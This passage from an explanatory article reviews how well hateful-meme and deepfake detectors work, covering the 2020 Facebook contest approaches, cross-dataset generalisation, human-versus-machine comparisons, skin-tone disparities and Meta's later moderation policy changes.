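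Zhu also reused the part of UNITER that had already learned to judge whether a caption matches a picture. Zhu relabelled its outputs so that "match" became "harmless" and "no match" became "hateful". The AUROC on the development set rose from 0.765 to 0.778.

The skunk example may explain why this worked. A compliment about smell fits a picture of roses, and a remark about skunks fits a picture of a skunk, but the compliment doesn't fit the skunk. If many of Facebook's confounders are like this, a program can do fairly well by looking for mismatches between picture and text. That would work poorly outside the test, because many harmless jokes also depend on such mismatches.

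### Race and gender labels

Zhu also used FairFace, a program that estimates people's race and gender from their faces, and added its estimates to the information about each meme. Almost half of the hateful memes concerned race or ethnicity, and Zhu thought it unrealistic to expect a model to learn to identify race from a few thousand examples. According to Fitzpatrick, the final step was a simple rule that used the text, race label, web entities and skin tone to detect racism, but Zhu's paper doesn't describe this rule.

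Using race and gender classifiers raises an ethical problem. They sort people by appearance, without their consent, and can be wrong. If a platform used the results for moderation, its decision to remove a post could depend on the colour of someone's skin.

Kingsterdam tried a similar idea, and the results show how unreliable these guesses can be. The team used an object-detection program with labels such as "Nigerian" and "Muslimah". For memes about Black people and Muslims, the program returned a mix of labels, including Nigerian, Ugandan and Ethiopian, although nobody can tell nationality from a face. It also missed guns and wheelchairs in several pictures. The labels did not improve the team's score.

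Giving a program some information about race could help it detect hate speech, because under Facebook's definition the same sentence can be an attack when it accompanies a picture of one group and harmless when it accompanies another. But the program could also learn to treat a Black face as a sign of hate and flag harmless posts by the people the policy is supposed to protect. The confounders offer some protection against this during training, because they include harmless memes with the same faces. A separate rule based on skin tone may not have that protection, and neither AUROC nor accuracy would reveal the problem, since both combine the results for all groups into one number.

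## Do detectors cope better with unfamiliar material today?

Detectors cope somewhat better today, mostly when their developers supply examples of the new material. Meme classifiers now beat the 2020 winners on Facebook's own test, but one trained only on Facebook's memes can still do little better than guessing on memes about another subject. Deepfake detectors have a similar problem. In one large test on videos that circulated online in 2024, the best commercial detector was right 78% of the time, and three open-source detectors that had done well on older tests scored much closer to chance.

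### From Facebook's memes to Pinterest

Facebook gave entrants the text of each meme separately. On a real platform, software first has to read the words from the image, and it makes mistakes. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, collected 2,840 memes from the image-sharing site Pinterest to see how much this and other differences matter. They took a sample that matched a Facebook development set of 540 memes, 37% of them hateful, and used it to test models trained only on Facebook's memes.

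The table shows some of their F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Model | Facebook memes, supplied text | Facebook memes, text read by software | Pinterest memes, text read by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion (image and text) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| MMBT-Grid (image and text) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
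| CLIP with a simple classifier (image only) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Late Fusion's score fell by 0.028 when software read the text, and by another 0.094 on the Pinterest memes. MMBT-Grid and Text BERT lost more from the misread text, but then did slightly better on the Pinterest memes. CLIP's score did not drop, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet.

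CLIP scored only slightly higher than a program that calls every meme hateful would. If 37% of the memes are hateful, that program has a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.54. The other models scored below 0.54 even on Facebook's memes.

The Pinterest labels are also rough. The researchers counted a meme as hateful if it came up in a search for a phrase such as "sexist memes", and as harmless if it came up in a search for a word such as "wholesome". Some of the search terms were slurs, which Facebook had mostly kept out of its dataset. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were plain text and 7% were screenshots, and Facebook's dataset had few of either. The drop for Late Fusion therefore has several possible causes.

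### Do the models use the picture?

In *Text or Image?* (2024), Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues took 100 hateful memes showing famous people and made two harmless versions of each. They replaced the person in one version, for example swapping Anne Frank and Adolf Hitler, and used a program to change the text in the other. They then tested three multimodal models, including VisualBERT and UNITER.

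The models often changed their answer when the text changed but tended to keep it when only the picture changed. Their F1 averaged 0.18 higher on the changed texts than on the changed pictures. The researchers also estimated how much each word and picture patch contributed to a prediction, and the words accounted for 83% on average.

A text-only model did about as well as VisualBERT on unfamiliar memes. The researchers trained it on roughly 107,000 social media posts and no memes. Its F1 scores on three meme collections, averaged across the hateful and harmless classes, were 0.48, 0.53 and 0.52. VisualBERT's best scores after training on a different meme collection from the one in the test were 0.44, 0.60 and 0.51.

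This doesn't prove that the models ignored the pictures. Swapping Anne Frank for Hitler only helps a model that can recognise them, and Kingsterdam's system could not. An earlier study of Covid-19 memes used a different method and found that the picture counted for twice as much as the text. Aggarwal and colleagues reply that small changes to the input can mislead that method.

### Higher scores on the same test

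The best scores on Facebook's memes have risen. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and reached an AUROC of 0.911 and an accuracy of 82.1%. Without fine-tuning, the same model had an accuracy of 63.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 65.0%. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what the general-purpose models of 2026 can do.

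In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it for correct labels and good explanations. The model classified 82.0% of the unseen test set correctly, 5.5 percentage points more than HateDetectron had in 2020.

### The gap between datasets

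Mei and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one collection works on another. HarMeme is a collection of memes about Covid-19 and American politics. The table gives AUROC on HarMeme for RGCL (an earlier detector built on CLIP) and the fine-tuned Qwen model.

| Detector | Trained on HarMeme | Trained on Facebook's memes |
|---|---|---|
| RGCL | 0.918 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2VL-7B, ordinary classifier | 0.932 | 0.579 |
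| Qwen2VL-7B, with retrieval from HarMeme | 0.932 | 0.888 |

The newer, larger model transferred even worse than RGCL with its ordinary classifier, but using retrieval improved its transfer. The system turns each meme into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar memes close together. During training, it finds pairs of memes with similar embeddings, then moves them closer together if their labels match and further apart if they don't. The pairs with different labels serve much the same purpose as Facebook's benign confounders.

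When the system moves to a new subject, the researchers give it a store of labelled memes on that subject. For each new meme it finds the most similar ones in the store and lets them vote:

p = σ( Σ yₖ sₖ )

Here yₖ is +1 if a stored meme is hateful and −1 if it is harmless, sₖ is its similarity to the new meme, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the three nearest memes are two hateful ones, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a harmless one, with a similarity of 0.8. The total is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.7, which gives a score of about 0.67, so the system would classify the new meme as hateful. In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving at about 20 neighbours.

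The model needs no retraining, but somebody still has to label the examples. The stored examples came from HarMeme's training set of about 3,000 memes, so the material was no longer entirely unfamiliar. They also gave the system HarMeme's definition of harmful content, which differs from Facebook's. Part of the original gap may come from this difference in definition rather than from a failure to understand the memes.

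Retrieval helped less in the other direction. A model trained on HarMeme had an AUROC of 0.595 on Facebook's memes with its ordinary classifier and 0.771 with retrieval. Both were far below the 0.911 it reached when trained on Facebook's memes. The confounders may explain this, since the nearest neighbour of a hateful meme can be a harmless one with the same picture or text.

### People against deepfake detectors

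*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary people with the winning model from Facebook's deepfake contest. In the main experiment, people watched clips from a set of 50, half of them fake, and rated their confidence that each was a deepfake. Recruited participants were right 66% of the time, people who found the website on their own 69%, and the model 80%. When the researchers averaged each group's answers for each clip, accuracy rose to 76% for the recruited participants and 80% for the others.

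In another experiment, 82% of the participants who had seen at least ten pairs of videos scored higher than the model's 65% in the contest. The comparison is unfair because the participants saw each fake next to its original and only had to choose between them, while the model had to judge single clips from a different and harder set.

The researchers also showed people the model's estimate and let them change their answers. The recruits' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, still below the model's 80%. Wrong estimates made people's answers worse. The model gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and the share of participants who judged it correctly fell from 56% to 34% after they saw that estimate. The researchers suggest that the model failed because the video had altered lip movements rather than a swapped face.

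Facebook made the 50 clips itself, so they favoured a model that had trained on similar ones. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two older detectors that had never trained on Facebook's data. On 70 of Facebook's clips, 1,901 students were right 63% of the time, while the detectors were right 49% and 39% of the time. The better detector caught 83% of the fakes, but only because it called most clips fake, including 86% of the genuine ones.

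The result was the opposite for still pictures of faces that a neural network had generated from scratch. One detector was right on 97% of them, while students did little better than guessing. All the fake faces came from a single generator, StyleGAN2, so this doesn't show that the detector could recognise fakes from other generators.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 200 people and 95 detectors. It used a standard collection of YouTube-based videos and a new set that volunteers filmed at home on their phones. People averaged 74% on the standard videos and 78% on the phone videos, while detectors averaged 61% and 54%. In the phone videos, the volunteers moved around, and their faces were often at an angle or in poor light.

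Combining all the detectors raised their accuracy to 87% on the standard videos but only to 61% on the phone videos, so most of them seem to have shared the same weakness. Combining people's ratings gave 93% accuracy on the phone videos. That took about six people per video, which a court or newsroom could manage but a platform could not for every upload. Participants also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike most people scrolling through a feed.

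People's errors were mostly missed fakes, while detectors' errors were mostly genuine videos flagged as fake. *Deepfake detection* (2020) had already found, using 120 clips from Facebook's dataset, that detectors struggled with some fakes that people found very easy to spot. These differences are a reason to use both, provided people don't simply defer to the software.

### Differences by skin tone

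In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), Facebook researchers Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues later checked whether the five winning detectors worked equally well for everyone. They used Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of 3,011 paid participants. Eight annotators rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Part of the contest's private test came from the same recordings, so they could match these ratings to 4,945 of the test's clips.

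All five winners had their lowest weighted precision on type VI. The researchers report the scores as logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, Seferbekov's weighted precision fell from about 24% on type I to 4.5% on type VI, and NTechLab's fell from about 24% to 8%. But every winner did better on type IV than on types II and III.

Weighted precision also depends on how many real and fake clips each group contains, so it can exaggerate or hide a difference between groups. But log loss was also higher for people with darker skin, and the genuine clips that all five detectors called fake mostly showed people with darker skin. On a platform, such errors would cast doubt on genuine videos of these people more often than on those of others.

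People may have the same weakness. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, recruits were 8.8 percentage points less accurate on clips showing someone with dark skin. The model was 11.8 points less accurate on them, but there were only 12 such clips, so that difference could be due to chance.

### Deepfakes from 2024 and after

Facebook's 2020 dataset contained altered videos of real people but no fully AI-generated videos. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on both kinds in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 45 hours of video, along with audio and images, from posts that social media users and users of the detection site TrueMedia.org had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages.

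The table shows the AUROC of three open-source video detectors. For the last column, the researchers trained each detector further on 60% of the new material and tested it on the rest.

| Detector | Earlier tests | 2024 material | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

GenConViT is the most relevant detector here because it had already been trained and tested on Facebook's dataset. GenConViT and FTCN were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from a fully generative system, such as OpenAI's Sora, than on the other videos. Further training with examples of such videos cut this difference to about 5%. Both detectors still performed poorly on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, or in which someone had altered an object or the background.

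The best commercial video detector had an accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.79. The researchers estimate that trained analysts would reach at least 90%, because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. That estimate is probably too high, since the labellers could search for a video's original source and could also agree on a wrong label. The test is also harder than an ordinary feed, because it consists of posts that someone already suspected. The commercial detectors were the versions available in December 2024, so newer ones may do better.

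The newest contest looks more encouraging, but it covers less. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, asked entrants to detect fake faces in still pictures that the organisers had blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged. Some pictures had swapped faces and others had altered expressions or poses, but none was fully generated.

The organisers released the public test set only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the top entries on a private set with one more face-altering method and two more kinds of damage. The winner's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.922 to 0.917, while the third-placed team's fell from 0.923 to 0.869 and the seventh's from 0.842 to 0.762. The winner had adapted DINOv3, a large model pretrained on a huge and varied collection of images, and trained it at many image sizes.

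This suggests that a good detector can now cope with damage and with a new method of the same general kind. But all the pictures came from one collection of celebrity videos, so they were much less varied than the internet half of Facebook's test. A companion contest, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), used more than 250,000 images. Its organisers concluded that performance had improved substantially but the problem was "not yet solved".

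### What Meta does now

None of these scores measures Meta's own software, which, by Schroepfer's account in 2020, would only borrow ideas from the winning deepfake detector.

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company's automated systems would stop scanning for every kind of violation and focus on illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. Kaplan said Meta was making the change because the systems made too many mistakes. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

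That estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, but it covers removals of every kind, so it is weak evidence about hateful memes or deepfakes in particular. It also doesn't measure how much harmful material the systems missed. The decision reflects which mistakes Meta prefers to make, and isn't evidence that detectors had become worse.

Meta loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time. For example, it dropped a line that banned comparing women to household objects, the kind of insult in the "dishwasher" memes from Facebook's dataset. A classifier that reproduced the 2020 labels perfectly could therefore remove posts that Meta now allows.

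Meta has moved from removing AI-made videos towards labelling them. Its 2020 policy banned only videos in which AI made people appear to say things they had not said. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised this policy as too narrow in February 2024. That April, Meta announced that it would label a wider range of AI-made material and remove AI-made videos only if they broke its other rules.

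The labels depend on uploaders to disclose that they used AI, or on hidden markers that some AI tools add to files. This avoids judging a video by its appearance, but a forger can choose not to disclose the use of AI and pick a tool that adds no marker. Groh and colleagues also note that many of the most worrying deepfakes first appear on social media with such file information already missing.
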